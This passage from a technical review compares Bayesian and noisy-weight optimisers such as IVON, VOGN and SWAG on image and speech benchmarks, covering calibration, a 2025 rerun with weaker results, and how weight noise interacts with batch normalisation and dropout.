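|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 82.6% | 67.8% | 1.38 | 0.067 |
| Adam | 81.0% | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.064 |
| MC dropout | 73.0% | 65.6% | 1.43 | 0.012 |
| OGN | 85.3% | 65.8% | 1.60 | 0.128 |
| VOGN | 73.9% | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 |

VOGN was one point more accurate than Adam and 0.4 points less accurate than SGD. Its NLL was almost the same as SGD's, but its ECE was less than half as large. MC dropout had the lowest ECE and the lowest accuracy. Osawa and colleagues say they had to tune its dropout rate excessively to get this result.

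The comparison with OGN is the most informative about the noise itself. Adding noise raised accuracy by 1.6 points and cut ECE from 0.128 to 0.029. This gain combines the effects of noise during training and averaging at test time, which cannot be separated because there is no result for VOGN's mean weights alone. VOGN's weight decay was also about twice OGN's. Part of the gain only closed OGN's gap to SGD and Adam, which both did better than OGN on all three validation measures.

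VOGN also fitted the training photographs less closely. It overfitted less than SGD, with a gap between training and validation accuracy of 6.5 points, against 14.8 for SGD. But a smaller gap does not by itself mean a better network. When Osawa and colleagues made the prior variance ten times larger, the gap grew from 2.3 to 6.4 points, and validation accuracy rose too.

On CIFAR-10, VOGN was never the most accurate method, though its NLL was best or practically tied for best with three of the four set-ups:

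| Network | Accuracy: Adam | MC dropout | VOGN | NLL: Adam | MC dropout | VOGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, no augmentation | 67.7% | 67.7% | 67.3% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| AlexNet, no augmentation | 67.9% | 72.2% | 69.0% | 2.83 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | 73.6% | 77.0% | 75.5% | 1.48 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-18 | 86.0% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

These networks were far from the best available. Adam reached 86.0% with ResNet-18, well below the 92.4% that Shen and colleagues later got with AdamW and a network also called ResNet-18. The results are therefore better evidence that VOGN can train several kinds of network than evidence about which method is best.

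VOGN's advantage over Bayes by Backprop is clearer. On LeNet-5, Bayes by Backprop reached 64.6% accuracy after 800 epochs, while VOGN reached 67.3% after 210. When a network had to learn ten tasks in sequence without revisiting old data, VOGN did at least as well with 100 epochs per task as a method based on Bayes by Backprop did with 800. Each task used the same handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently.

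### IVON on ImageNet

Shen and colleagues used a larger network, ResNet-50, with 25.6 million weights, and trained it for 200 epochs. Each of eight processors drew its own noise, so each step averaged eight draws. Training took about 30 hours with every optimiser. Unlike the 2019 study, theirs reports the mean prediction and the averaged prediction separately:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
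| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean prediction | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, averaged prediction | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

IVON's averaged prediction was 2.3 points more accurate than AdamW but only 0.8 points more accurate than SGD. Most of the gain over SGD came from using the mean weights alone, and averaging 64 networks added less than 0.2 points. Averaging improved calibration much more, since the mean weights alone were hardly better calibrated than SGD. SGD's accuracy varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points against less than 0.1 for IVON, so the size of the lead over SGD is somewhat uncertain.

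### Better weights or better averaging

The same split is available for four networks on three smaller datasets. The third dataset, TinyImageNet, is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. From smallest to largest, the networks are ResNet-20, DenseNet-121 (1 million weights), PreResNet-110 (4 million) and ResNet-18 (11 million). PreResNet-110 is deeper and narrower than ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy: SGD | IVON mean | IVON averaged | ECE: SGD | IVON mean | IVON averaged |
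|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 91.9% | 92.5% | 92.7% | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| | DenseNet-121 | 92.5% | 93.3% | 93.5% | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| | PreResNet-110 | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.010 |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 67.2% | 67.9% | 68.3% | 0.059 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| | DenseNet-121 | 70.7% | 72.7% | 73.7% | 0.131 | 0.119 | 0.022 |
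| | PreResNet-110 | 74.2% | 75.2% | 75.8% | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.030 |
| | ResNet-18 | 74.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0.021 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-20 | 51.1% | 50.7% | 50.9% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| | DenseNet-121 | 56.6% | 58.5% | 58.9% | 0.126 | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| | PreResNet-110 | 59.4% | 60.9% | 61.3% | 0.176 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| | ResNet-18 | 61.4% | 62.4% | 62.7% | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.019 |

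Across the twelve rows, IVON's mean prediction is on average 0.8 points more accurate than SGD, and averaging adds another 0.4, so most of the accuracy gain comes from training with noise. Most of the calibration gain comes from averaging, since the average ECE falls from 0.090 for SGD to 0.076 for IVON's mean prediction and 0.024 for its averaged prediction.

Individual networks can differ a lot from this pattern. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, IVON's mean weights are no more accurate than SGD's, clearly worse calibrated, and have a higher NLL (1.284 against 1.083). Averaging lowers the NLL to 0.912 and cuts ECE from 0.152 to 0.021. ResNet-18's mean prediction has a higher ECE than SGD on all three datasets. A possible reason is that training favours weights that still classify correctly after a random disturbance. This may widen the gap between the correct class's score and the others more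 than a network without noise needs, which leaves the mean network overconfident.

With PreResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the mean prediction is one point more accurate than SGD, and averaging adds another 0.6 points. On TinyImageNet, the same network gets nearly all its benefit from the mean weights. Its NLL falls from 2.040 with SGD to 1.584 at the mean and 1.550 with averaging. For ResNet-18 on that dataset, the corresponding values are 1.811, 1.776 and 1.528, so about seven-eighths of the improvement comes from averaging. Both networks used the same IVON settings, and nothing in the experiments explains the difference.

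ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet is the only case where IVON is less accurate than SGD, although the difference is within the variation between runs. Averaging also raises the ECE there from 0.020 to 0.060. With 272,000 weights, the network is small for 200 classes, and SGD already gives it good calibration on this dataset. Averaging probably makes it underconfident. Averaging helps calibration most when the mean network is overconfident, and overconfident networks are usually large enough to fit their training data closely.

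It is less certain that the noise makes the mean weights more accurate, because IVON, unlike SGD, also divides each step by an estimate of curvature. AdaHessian, which also scales its steps by estimated curvature but adds no weight noise, was less accurate than IVON's mean prediction in all twelve cases. This suggests that curvature scaling alone is not enough, but AdaHessian was also unstable on several networks. When Shen and colleagues started ResNet-20 with about a third of the usual noise on CIFAR-10, the averaged prediction still reached 92.3%, above SGD's 91.9%, so part of the gain on that network may come from something other than noise. A version of IVON with only its noise switched off would show whether the noise causes the gain, as OGN partly does for VOGN.

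### Comparison with other Bayesian methods

The most detailed comparison uses ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, which Shen and colleagues chose because Bayes by Backprop is difficult to apply to larger problems. One competing method, SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian), trains a network with SGD, holds the learning rate constant for the last 40 epochs, and fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD passes through. This Gaussian includes some correlations between weights. The Laplace method fits a Gaussian to the last layer's weights only.

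| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 90.0% | 0.589 | 0.074 | 0.170 |
| SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 | 0.139 |
| Laplace, last layer | 91.5% | 0.284 | 0.033 | 0.129 |
| MC dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 | 0.120 |
| SWAG | 92.5% | 0.230 | 0.024 | 0.112 |
| VOGN | 92.4% | 0.226 | 0.008 | 0.111 |
| IVON, averaged | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 | 0.108 |
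| Deep ensemble of five | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 | 0.096 |
| Multi-IVON, five runs | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 | 0.087 |

Among the methods that train one network, IVON has the best or joint best figure in every column, but it leads VOGN and SWAG by only about 0.3 points in accuracy and 0.01 in NLL. MC dropout matches IVON's ECE with 32 passes instead of 64. Bayes by Backprop learns the same kind of Gaussian as IVON and starts from the same noise, yet it is less accurate than SGD and has a higher ECE, so how an algorithm trains the noise matters a great deal.

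The deep ensemble is better than a single IVON run on every metric except ECE. It takes five times as much compute to train, but needs only five forward passes per prediction instead of 64. For a model that will make many predictions, the ensemble could use less compute overall.

Multi-IVON combines five independent IVON runs, so it can be compared fairly with a deep ensemble. It improves on the ensemble's accuracy by 0.8 points and its NLL by 0.019. Its ECE is twice the ensemble's, probably because averaging both within and between runs makes it underconfident. An earlier version of Multi-IVON won the 2021 competition, also by a narrow lead. On CIFAR-10, its predicted classes agreed with those of the reference posterior on 78.7% of images, against 77.8% for a similar combination of SWAG runs. On a set of medical images, the SWAG combination agreed more often, at 89.0% against 88.4%.

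The advantage over ordinary ensembles may disappear as more networks are added. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, compared ensembles of up to 20 ordinary networks with ensembles of Bayesian ones on image, text and molecular data. Ensembles of SWAG posteriors had the better average rank for the log-probability of the test data with five members, 2.4 against 2.7, but ordinary ensembles ranked better with ten, 2.2 against 2.9. They report the same overall pattern for IVON. Multi-IVON's result with five runs is consistent with this, but it does not show that weight noise would improve a larger ensemble.

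### Unfamiliar and corrupted images

A network trained only on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 should be less confident on images from other classes. Shen and colleagues tested this by giving their ResNet-20 networks images from SVHN (house numbers) and Flowers102 (flower photographs in 102 classes). They used each network's uncertainty to separate these images from the CIFAR-10 test set.

One measure is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass. Lower is better. The other, AUROC, is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image gets a more confident prediction than a random unfamiliar one. A score of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

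| Method | SVHN: wrongly passed | SVHN: AUROC | Flowers102: wrongly passed | Flowers102: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 20.7% | 86.7% | 22.1% | 86.3% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 24.5% | 87.0% | 22.2% | 88.2% |
| Laplace, last layer | 19.8% | 86.9% | 20.5% | 86.9% |
| MC dropout | 20.7% | 88.0% | 20.3% | 87.8% |
| SWAG | 19.8% | 88.9% | 19.5% | 89.3% |
| VOGN | 17.2% | 89.3% | 18.1% | 89.0% |
| IVON | 17.4% | 89.2% | 17.8% | 89.0% |

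IVON detects unfamiliar images somewhat better than SGD, but VOGN does equally well, and SWAG has a slightly higher AUROC on the flowers. Shen and colleagues describe IVON as consistently better on this task, which is true against SGD but not against VOGN or SWAG. The comparison omits deep ensembles and IVON's mean prediction, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from averaging. Osawa and colleagues also found mixed results when they tested VOGN in 2019 on SVHN and photographs of scenes, and they write that the detection measures "do not provide a clear story across architectures".

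Good detection of unfamiliar images does not rule out the errors that a diagonal Gaussian makes in simple models, because the task requires only that these images get lower confidence than familiar ones, not that the confidence has the right value. House numbers and flowers are also easier to tell from animals and vehicles than the unfamiliar inputs that a system may meet in use.

Corrupted photographs keep their correct labels, so they allow a direct test of accuracy and calibration. Shen and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with distortions such as blur and noise at five levels of severity. IVON did best at low severity. SWAG was clearly ahead at high severity, though IVON still did better than SGD. SWAG's correlated Gaussian might explain its lead, but so might its averaging of weights over many training steps.

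### Predicting test loss from the learned noise

Shen and colleagues also used IVON's variances to estimate test loss without test data. For each training example, the method approximates how the network's output would change if that example had been left out of training. The change is the example's prediction error multiplied by the variance of the output, which depends on the learned noise, so leaving out an example should alter the prediction more when the network is uncertain about it. The estimate is the average loss of the altered predictions.

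On ImageNet, this estimate closely followed the test loss throughout training. A similar estimate from AdamW's squared gradients fell close to zero, as the training loss did. The learned variances therefore contain useful information about the network. But the researchers chose the starting curvature h₀ partly because it made IVON's estimate accurate, and a user without test data could not choose it that way.

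On CIFAR-10, the uncertainty estimates used h₀ = 0.1 instead of 0.5, which increased the noise and reduced accuracy. The mean prediction reached 93.7% with ResNet-18 and 93.5% with PreResNet-110, in both cases about half a point below the main experiments and slightly below SGD. On ImageNet, with a smaller h₀ and 100 epochs instead of 200, IVON's lead over AdamW was only 0.3 points. The best noise level for estimating uncertainty apparently differs from the best one for accuracy.

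### How fair the comparisons are

For the twelve smaller comparisons, Shen and colleagues tuned every optimiser on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10 and then reused the settings, changing only AdamW's learning rate. This treats the optimisers alike and shows that IVON's settings can carry over to other networks, but it doesn't show how the optimisers would compare if each had its best settings for each network. They used five random seeds. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, IVON's mean prediction and SGD differ by 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference and uneven tuning is a more serious concern.

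On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, AdamW reached 64.1%, ten points below SGD, and on TinyImageNet the gap was 14 points. Shen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. All optimisers had a weight decay of 0.0002, but its effect scales with the learning rate, which was 0.002 for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD. AdamW therefore pulled the weights towards zero about fifty times less at each step, before counting SGD's momentum. On ImageNet, AdamW had a weight decay of 0.1 and came within 1.5 points of SGD. IVON's leads of 10 to 15 points over AdamW on the smaller datasets probably reflect weak regularisation of AdamW more than any benefit of noise.

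SGD is a better baseline, but it too may be weaker than it could be. The ordinary ResNet-18 that Jacobson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 reached 79.3%, compared with 74.5% for SGD and 75.1% for IVON here. Their training procedure was different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap of almost five points between the two ordinary networks is much larger than IVON's 0.6-point lead over SGD, and it is unknown whether IVON would still lead with the better procedure.

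Another weakness is that the calibration results do not include temperature scaling, which might have removed much of SGD's ECE of 0.113 on CIFAR-100 without any extra passes. Wenger and colleagues included it in their 2025 benchmark on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Temperature scaling, deep ensembles and their own variational method were among the best calibrated methods throughout, while an ordinary variational method with a KL penalty was not. Temperature scaling also did well on heavily corrupted images. The benchmark did not include IVON, so there is still no direct test of whether IVON's averaging improves on a temperature-scaled SGD network.

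Fewer passes can be enough, because Shen and colleagues found that most of the benefit comes from the first few networks in the average. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) avoids sampling altogether when estimating the uncertainty of networks trained with IVON. However, its method fits a scaling factor for each layer on validation data, and one attraction of the Bayesian approach is that calibration should not need a separate correction.

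### The 2025 rerun

*Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) proposes optimisers of its own and uses IVON as one of the baselines. Its experiments closely follow some of those from 2024 and reuse the 2024 settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three random seeds and 64 passes. The results are quite different:

| Network and dataset | Method | Accuracy, 2024 | Accuracy, 2025 | ECE, 2024 | ECE, 2025 |
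|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 91.9% | 90.9% | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| | IVON, mean | 92.5% | 89.2% | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| | IVON, averaged | 92.7% | 89.9% | 0.008 | 0.028 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | SGD | 70.7% | 64.9% | 0.131 | 0.096 |
| | IVON, mean | 72.7% | 59.9% | 0.119 | 0.092 |
| | IVON, averaged | 73.7% | 60.7% | 0.022 | 0.071 |

IVON's mean weights were less accurate than SGD's weights, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 points on CIFAR-100. Averaging still improved accuracy, NLL and ECE on both datasets, though it lowered ECE by less than in 2024. On CIFAR-10, SWAG and MC dropout beat IVON on all three measures, with accuracies of 91.8% and 92.3%. SGD was better than IVON at detecting SVHN images, with an AUROC of 86.4% compared with 83.6%. The rerun supports the claim that averaging improves the probabilities, but not the claim that training with noise finds better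 weights.

The training must have differed between the two studies, because SGD also lost six points on CIFAR-100. IVON may be more sensitive than SGD to such differences, because the same h₀ and λ can produce a different noise level when the number of training steps changes. The rerun is good evidence that IVON's published settings do not guarantee its published results, but weaker evidence about what IVON can achieve after tuning.

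The results were more favourable to IVON on Fashion-MNIST, the only dataset in the rerun for which the researchers tuned the settings extensively. With the small network LeNet, IVON's mean prediction reached 90.7% accuracy, against 90.0% for AdamW and 89.6% for SGD. Averaging raised IVON's accuracy to 91.1% and lowered its ECE from 0.018 to 0.013, compared with 0.022 for SGD.

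## Batch normalisation, dropout and other regularisers

The networks in the image experiments also used other regularisers, which can change the effect of weight noise. Batch normalisation causes the most problems. Shen and colleagues report that IVON "does not go well with batch normalization", and they used a different kind of normalisation in their ImageNet ResNet-50. The most likely reason is that batch normalisation stores averages from networks with noisy weights, then applies them to a network with different weights. Dropout is itself a form of weight noise, so if only one of the methods being compared uses it, the effect of learned noise can't be isolated.

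### Weight noise in batch-normalised networks

IVON's ResNet-50 used filter response normalisation, which Singh and Krishnan introduced in 2019, instead of batch normalisation. This method divides each channel of an image's intermediate output by that channel's root mean square over all positions in the same image, without using other images in the batch. The network then applies a learned scale and offset, followed by a variant of ReLU with a learned threshold. IVON's lead over SGD on ImageNet therefore applies to a network that differs from the usual ResNet-50.

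Osawa and colleagues found that VOGN, by contrast, worked with standard batch normalisation at its default settings. They did not model uncertainty in the layer's scale and offset or apply weight decay to them.

Another variational optimiser, noisy K-FAC, also worked with batch normalisation. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2017) presents it as an efficient way to learn correlated noise. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full covariance matrix of the weights has about 500 billion distinct entries. Noisy K-FAC approximates it with one matrix for the layer's inputs and another for the gradients at its outputs, which together have about a million distinct entries.

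*Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) reports CIFAR-10 results for noisy K-FAC and a refinement of it, using a half-width version of the convolutional network VGG16. Noisy K-FAC reached 85.5% accuracy with neither batch normalisation nor data augmentation and 92.0% with both. The runs with batch normalisation also used a prior variance (η) of 1.0 instead of 0.1, so normalisation was not the only change. Still, weight noise and batch normalisation can clearly work together, so the problem with IVON must depend on something more specific, such as the size of the noise or the way the algorithm learns it.

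### Statistics collected from noisy networks

During training, batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean from each unit's weighted sum and divides the result by the batch standard deviation. At test time it uses running averages of the training means and variances, so that a prediction doesn't depend on the other inputs in the batch. With weight noise, these running averages are computed from networks with noisy weights.

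A unit with a 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 inputs. Suppose these inputs are uncorrelated, each with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and the squares of the mean weights sum to 1. Without noise, the weighted sum has a variance of 1. If the noise on every weight has σ = 0.02, it adds 576 × 0.02² = 0.23 to this variance on average, and the running variance settles near 1.23.

The mean prediction then has the wrong scale. Its weighted sums have a variance of 1, but the layer divides them by √1.23 = 1.11, so the output is about 10% too small. In a plain stack of such layers without offsets, the output is 19% too small after two layers and 65% too small after ten. Learned offsets and the shortcut connections in a ResNet change these figures but don't remove the mismatch.

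The averaged prediction has a different problem. In a sampled network, the variance of the weighted sum roughly matches the running average, but the mean does not. In the example, one draw of the noise typically shifts the weighted sum by 0.24. During training, all examples in a batch share the same draw, so subtracting the batch mean removes the shift. The running mean is an average over many draws, so subtracting it does not remove the shift from any particular draw. Every unit in a sampled network therefore has a random offset of about 0.22 standard deviations, which was not present in the inputs to later layers during training.

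The error in scale grows with σ², which may be why VOGN was less affected. On ImageNet, Osawa and colleagues multiplied the effective sample size by five, which lowers the noise variance by up to a factor of five. With the full reduction, the output in the example would be about 2% too small instead of 10%. This conjecture fits both results but needs to be tested by measuring the mismatch directly.

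### The scale of normalised weights

The trouble could also arise because the output of a normalised layer doesn't depend on the scale of its weights. Doubling all the weights into a unit doubles both its weighted sum and the standard deviation that normalisation divides by, so the output is unchanged, as in the rescaling objection to flatness. The effect of the noise therefore depends on how far it turns the weight vector from its original direction, which is determined by σ divided by the vector's length.

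In the example with 576 weights, noise with σ = 0.02 has a typical length of 0.48. It turns a weight vector of length 1 by about 26 degrees, one of length 2 by 13 degrees and one of length 0.5 by 44 degrees. The same σ can therefore be mild in one layer and destructive in another. If weight decay shortens the weight vectors while σ stays the same, the noise becomes more destructive over time.

A network can also reduce the effect of the noise by making its weights larger. Doubling the length of the weight vector from 1 to 2 would halve the effect without changing σ. With λ = 50,000 and δ = 0.0002, this raises the weight-decay part of the variational objective by ½ × 10 × (4 − 1) = 15. The objective multiplies the average loss by 50,000, so a fall of 0.0003 in that loss is enough to offset the increase.

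Fully learned noise should grow with the weights, as in the earlier rescaling example. But IVON's curvature average changes slowly, so its noise may lag behind the weights.

Filter response normalisation is also insensitive to the scale of the weights, because doubling them doubles the root mean square it divides by. IVON nevertheless trains well with it. If scale insensitivity alone caused the failure with batch normalisation, switching to filter response normalisation should not have helped. The switch also removes the running averages, since filter response normalisation computes its statistics from each image in both training and testing. The mismatch between training and testing statistics is therefore the likelier cause.

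The inference isn't conclusive, because the replacement also removes the randomness that comes from sharing statistics across a batch. That randomness may interfere with IVON's curvature estimate, because any extra variation in the gradient makes the estimate less reliable.

### Batch normalisation as a source of noise

An example's normalised value depends on the other examples in its batch. With B independent examples, the batch mean typically differs from the mean over all the data by 1/√B standard deviations. The difference is 0.14 standard deviations for the batches of 50 that Shen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and 0.03 for batches of 1,000. The variation is smaller in convolutional layers, because the mean is also taken over positions in the image.

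This randomness has led to a Bayesian interpretation of batch normalisation, similar to that of MC dropout. The network makes several predictions for each test image, normalising with the statistics of a different randomly chosen training batch each time, and averages the resulting probabilities. The spread of the predictions gives an estimate of uncertainty. This method requires no change to training and no learned variance for each weight.

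A diagonal Gaussian disturbs each weight independently, whereas in batch normalisation an error in the batch mean or variance shifts or rescales a unit's whole output. Batch size largely determines how large these changes are, and the variational objective has no effect on them.

An ordinary network with batch normalisation is therefore already trained with noise. Switching to filter response normalisation removes this noise, and learned weight noise may partly compensate. If so, IVON's advantage over SGD should be larger in networks without batch normalisation. A fair test would compare IVON and SGD, each in the network that suits it.

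### Recomputed statistics and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to recompute the statistics after training. For the mean prediction, the program sets the weights to their means, passes training images through the network and stores the new averages. For the averaged prediction, it must repeat this for every sampled network. The standard procedure for SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the path of SGD, includes this step after each draw.

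Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics can take more computation than making the predictions. For 64 sampled networks and all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, this takes 82 million forward passes, while predicting labels for the 50,000 validation images takes 3.2 million. Using 5,000 training images for each network would reduce the 82 million passes to 320,000. The program must also store the statistics with each sampled network, or recompute them whenever it draws a new one.

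Layer normalisation avoids the issue because it computes the mean and variance across the units of one layer for each input, so it needs no running averages. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, and training it with IVON succeeded. This result is consistent with the running-statistics explanation, but language models differ from image networks in too many other ways for it to be a test.

*Make Me a BNN* (Franchi, 2024) starts with an ordinary trained network, attaches small Bayesian layers to its normalisation layers and fine-tunes for a few steps. This avoids training a large Bayesian network from the start, since Franchi considers such networks "highly unstable to train". Franchi reports state-of-the-art uncertainty estimates for image classification and segmentation. Because most of the training happens without weight noise, the results are relevant to averaging predictions but provide little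 evidence about whether noise finds better weights.

### Frozen statistics in spiking speech networks

Another option is to stop updating the running statistics. Abdennadher and Garner (2026) did this in *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs*, where they used IVON to train spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses. They froze the statistics in the IVON networks because this made those networks more stable under weight noise. A layer that uses the same frozen values in training and testing applies a fixed rescaling, so the mismatch disappears. The observation supports the explanation based on running statistics, but it concerns stability in one type of network and doesn't isolate the cause.

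They had a particular reason to expect weight noise to help spiking networks. A tiny change in a weight can make a spike appear or vanish, which changes the loss abruptly, and averaging over noisy weights smooths these jumps. Suppose a unit spikes when a weight exceeds 1. Without noise, its output jumps from 0 to 1 at that point. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, its expected output is 0.16 when the mean weight is 0.9, 0.50 when it is 1 and 0.84 when it is 1.1.

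The networks had two hidden layers and classified short recordings. Heidelberg Digits contains spoken digits in English and German, and Speech Commands contains 35 spoken keywords. IVON's predictions averaged 20 sampled networks:

| Dataset | Measure | Adam | IVON, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg Digits | Accuracy | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| | NLL | 0.055 | 0.023 |
| | Brier score | 0.029 | 0.011 |
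| Speech Commands | Accuracy | 77.0% | 79.9% |
| | ECE | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| | Brier score | 0.318 | 0.284 |

On the digits, IVON reduced the number of errors from about 40 to about 10 out of 2,088, but the networks differed in more than the optimiser. Adam's networks had a dropout rate of 0.1, while IVON's had no dropout and were the only ones with frozen statistics. Adam used batches of 128, while IVON used batches of 16 on the digits and 32 on the keywords. Because all networks trained for 30 epochs, IVON made eight times as many updates as Adam on the digits and four times as many on the keywords.

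Any of these differences could account for part of the gain. The digit dataset also has no separate validation set, although the learning rate in both arms depended on validation performance. If the test set was used for validation, the digit scores are somewhat optimistic.

Abdennadher and Garner also plotted the loss along lines through weight space and found that it was smoother with IVON. Averaging over Gaussian noise smooths the loss somewhat, whatever the quality of the weights. The plots therefore confirm that averaging smooths the loss, as expected, but they are weak evidence that the smoothing produced the better scores.

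### Dropout as multiplicative noise

Dropout with rate p sets each input to a layer to zero with probability p and divides the surviving inputs by 1 − p. This amounts to multiplying each input by a random number ξ with mean 1 and variance

α = p/(1 − p)

A dropout rate of 0.1 gives α = 0.11, and a rate of 0.5 gives α = 1. Gaussian dropout replaces the two possible values of ξ with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. In a wide layer the change makes little difference, because a sum of many independent random terms is close to Gaussian with either kind of noise.

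With inputs aᵢ and weights mᵢ, the unit's weighted sum becomes Σaᵢξᵢmᵢ. It has

mean Σaᵢmᵢ and variance α Σaᵢ²mᵢ²

Independent weight noise gives the same mean as Gaussian dropout and a variance of Σaᵢ²σᵢ². The variances match for every input when σᵢ = √α × |mᵢ|. For a single unit, Gaussian dropout is therefore weight noise whose size is a fixed fraction of each weight. The two differ across units because dropout noise on an input affects every unit that receives it, whereas independent weight noise affects each unit separately.

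Dropout noise is proportional to the size of each weight. At a dropout rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.5 gets σ = 0.17 and a weight of 0.01 gets σ = 0.003. IVON instead sets the noise according to how sensitive the loss is to each weight, so the small weight would receive more noise than the large one if the loss were less sensitive to it. Because dropout noise scales with the weights, enlarging the weights of a normalised layer doesn't weaken the noise's effect. The multiplicative noise of Trinh and colleagues has the same property.

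Dropout also produces the mismatch in running statistics when it comes just before a batch-normalised layer. If the inputs to that layer are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, a dropout rate of 0.5 doubles the variance of the weighted sum during training. When dropout is off at test time, the running variance is twice the actual variance, so the normalised output is 29% too small. The mismatch is therefore a general consequence of combining batch normalisation with noise that is removed at test time.

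When a network has both dropout and learned weight noise, their variances roughly add. If dropout makes the loss more sensitive to weight noise, training with the variational objective may reduce the learned noise. Dropout also adds randomness to the gradients IVON uses to estimate curvature. How these effects balance in a large network is an open question, and the balance could depend on the dropout rate.

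### Learning the dropout rate

Treating dropout as weight noise makes it possible to learn the dropout rate by optimising the variational objective. Kingma and colleagues did this in variational dropout, which they introduced with the local reparameterisation trick. Their method can learn a separate noise level α for each layer, unit or weight.

The method needs a prior whose penalty depends on α and not on the size of the weight. Otherwise the penalty would pull the weights towards zero as well as adjusting the noise. Kingma and colleagues used a prior that is uniform on the logarithm of the weight's size. For α up to 1, its KL penalty per weight is approximately

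constant − ½ ln α − 1.16α + 1.50α² − 0.59α³

The penalty falls as α rises, so the objective favours as much noise as the data allow. (This prior has infinite total probability, so it isn't a proper distribution, and the Bayesian justification is weaker than with a Gaussian prior.)

Learning the dropout rate helped most in small networks. On handwritten digits, Kingma and colleagues found that a fixed rate often made these networks underfit severely, while a learned rate could adapt to their limited size. Variational dropout can also underfit, so their CIFAR-10 experiments included a version with a scaled-down KL term.

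The full penalty can be strong enough to favour noise that destroys the fit. Raising α from 0.1 to 1, which corresponds to raising the dropout rate from 9% to 50%, lowers the penalty by about 1.30 per weight. For ResNet-20, with independent noise on each of its 272,000 weights, the total reduction is about 350,000. Divided by the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, this would offset an increase of 7 in the average loss. A network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has an average loss of only 2.30. Scaling the penalty down is a practical correction of the same kind as a cold posterior.

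### Dropout and weight decay in the comparisons

The spiking speech study is the clearest case of unequal dropout, with a rate of 0.1 for Adam and none for IVON. The dropout may have helped Adam, making the comparison harder for IVON, or it may have handicapped Adam if the networks were already underfitting, as the 77% accuracy on Speech Commands might suggest. Telling which happened would require runs of both optimisers with and without dropout.

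The choice of baseline can also affect how useful learned noise appears. In Osawa and colleagues' AlexNet runs without data augmentation, VOGN was more accurate than Adam but less accurate than MC dropout, so comparing VOGN only with Adam would miss the larger gain from dropout.

Weight decay also confounds some of the earlier comparisons, because it differed between the arms. Using the same settings in every arm isn't always fair either. Weight noise already regularises the network, so the best dropout rate and weight decay are probably lower with it than without it. Each arm therefore needs its own tuning over the same range of values.

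### Regularisers tested one at a time

A broader survey gives the least favourable result for random weight noise, though it didn't test learned noise. In *Regularisation in neural networks*, Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026) compared nine techniques on five image datasets and five tables of numerical data. They trained each network 15 times with each applicable technique and scored it by F1. For a given class, F1 combines how often the network is right when it predicts that class with the share of the class's members it finds, and the maximum score is 1.

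Their weight perturbation added small random values to every weight at intervals of several epochs. Opperman and colleagues chose the size and interval for each dataset in a search before the final runs. On the numerical data, perturbation changed the average F1 by at most 0.005. On the images, the final scores were far worse:

| Image dataset | Classes | No regulariser | Weight perturbation | Dropout |
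|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | 30 | 0.224 | 0.017 | 0.099 |
| Bean leaves | 3 | 0.561 | 0.501 | 0.470 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.740 | 0.033 | 0.477 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.810 | 0.018 | 0.644 |
| Shoes | 3 | 0.518 | 0.167 | 0.516 |

On the balls, CIFAR-10 and shoes datasets, networks with perturbation at first scored higher than ordinary ones, but their scores later collapsed. Opperman and colleagues conclude that perturbation improves generalisation early in training but is very destructive in later epochs.

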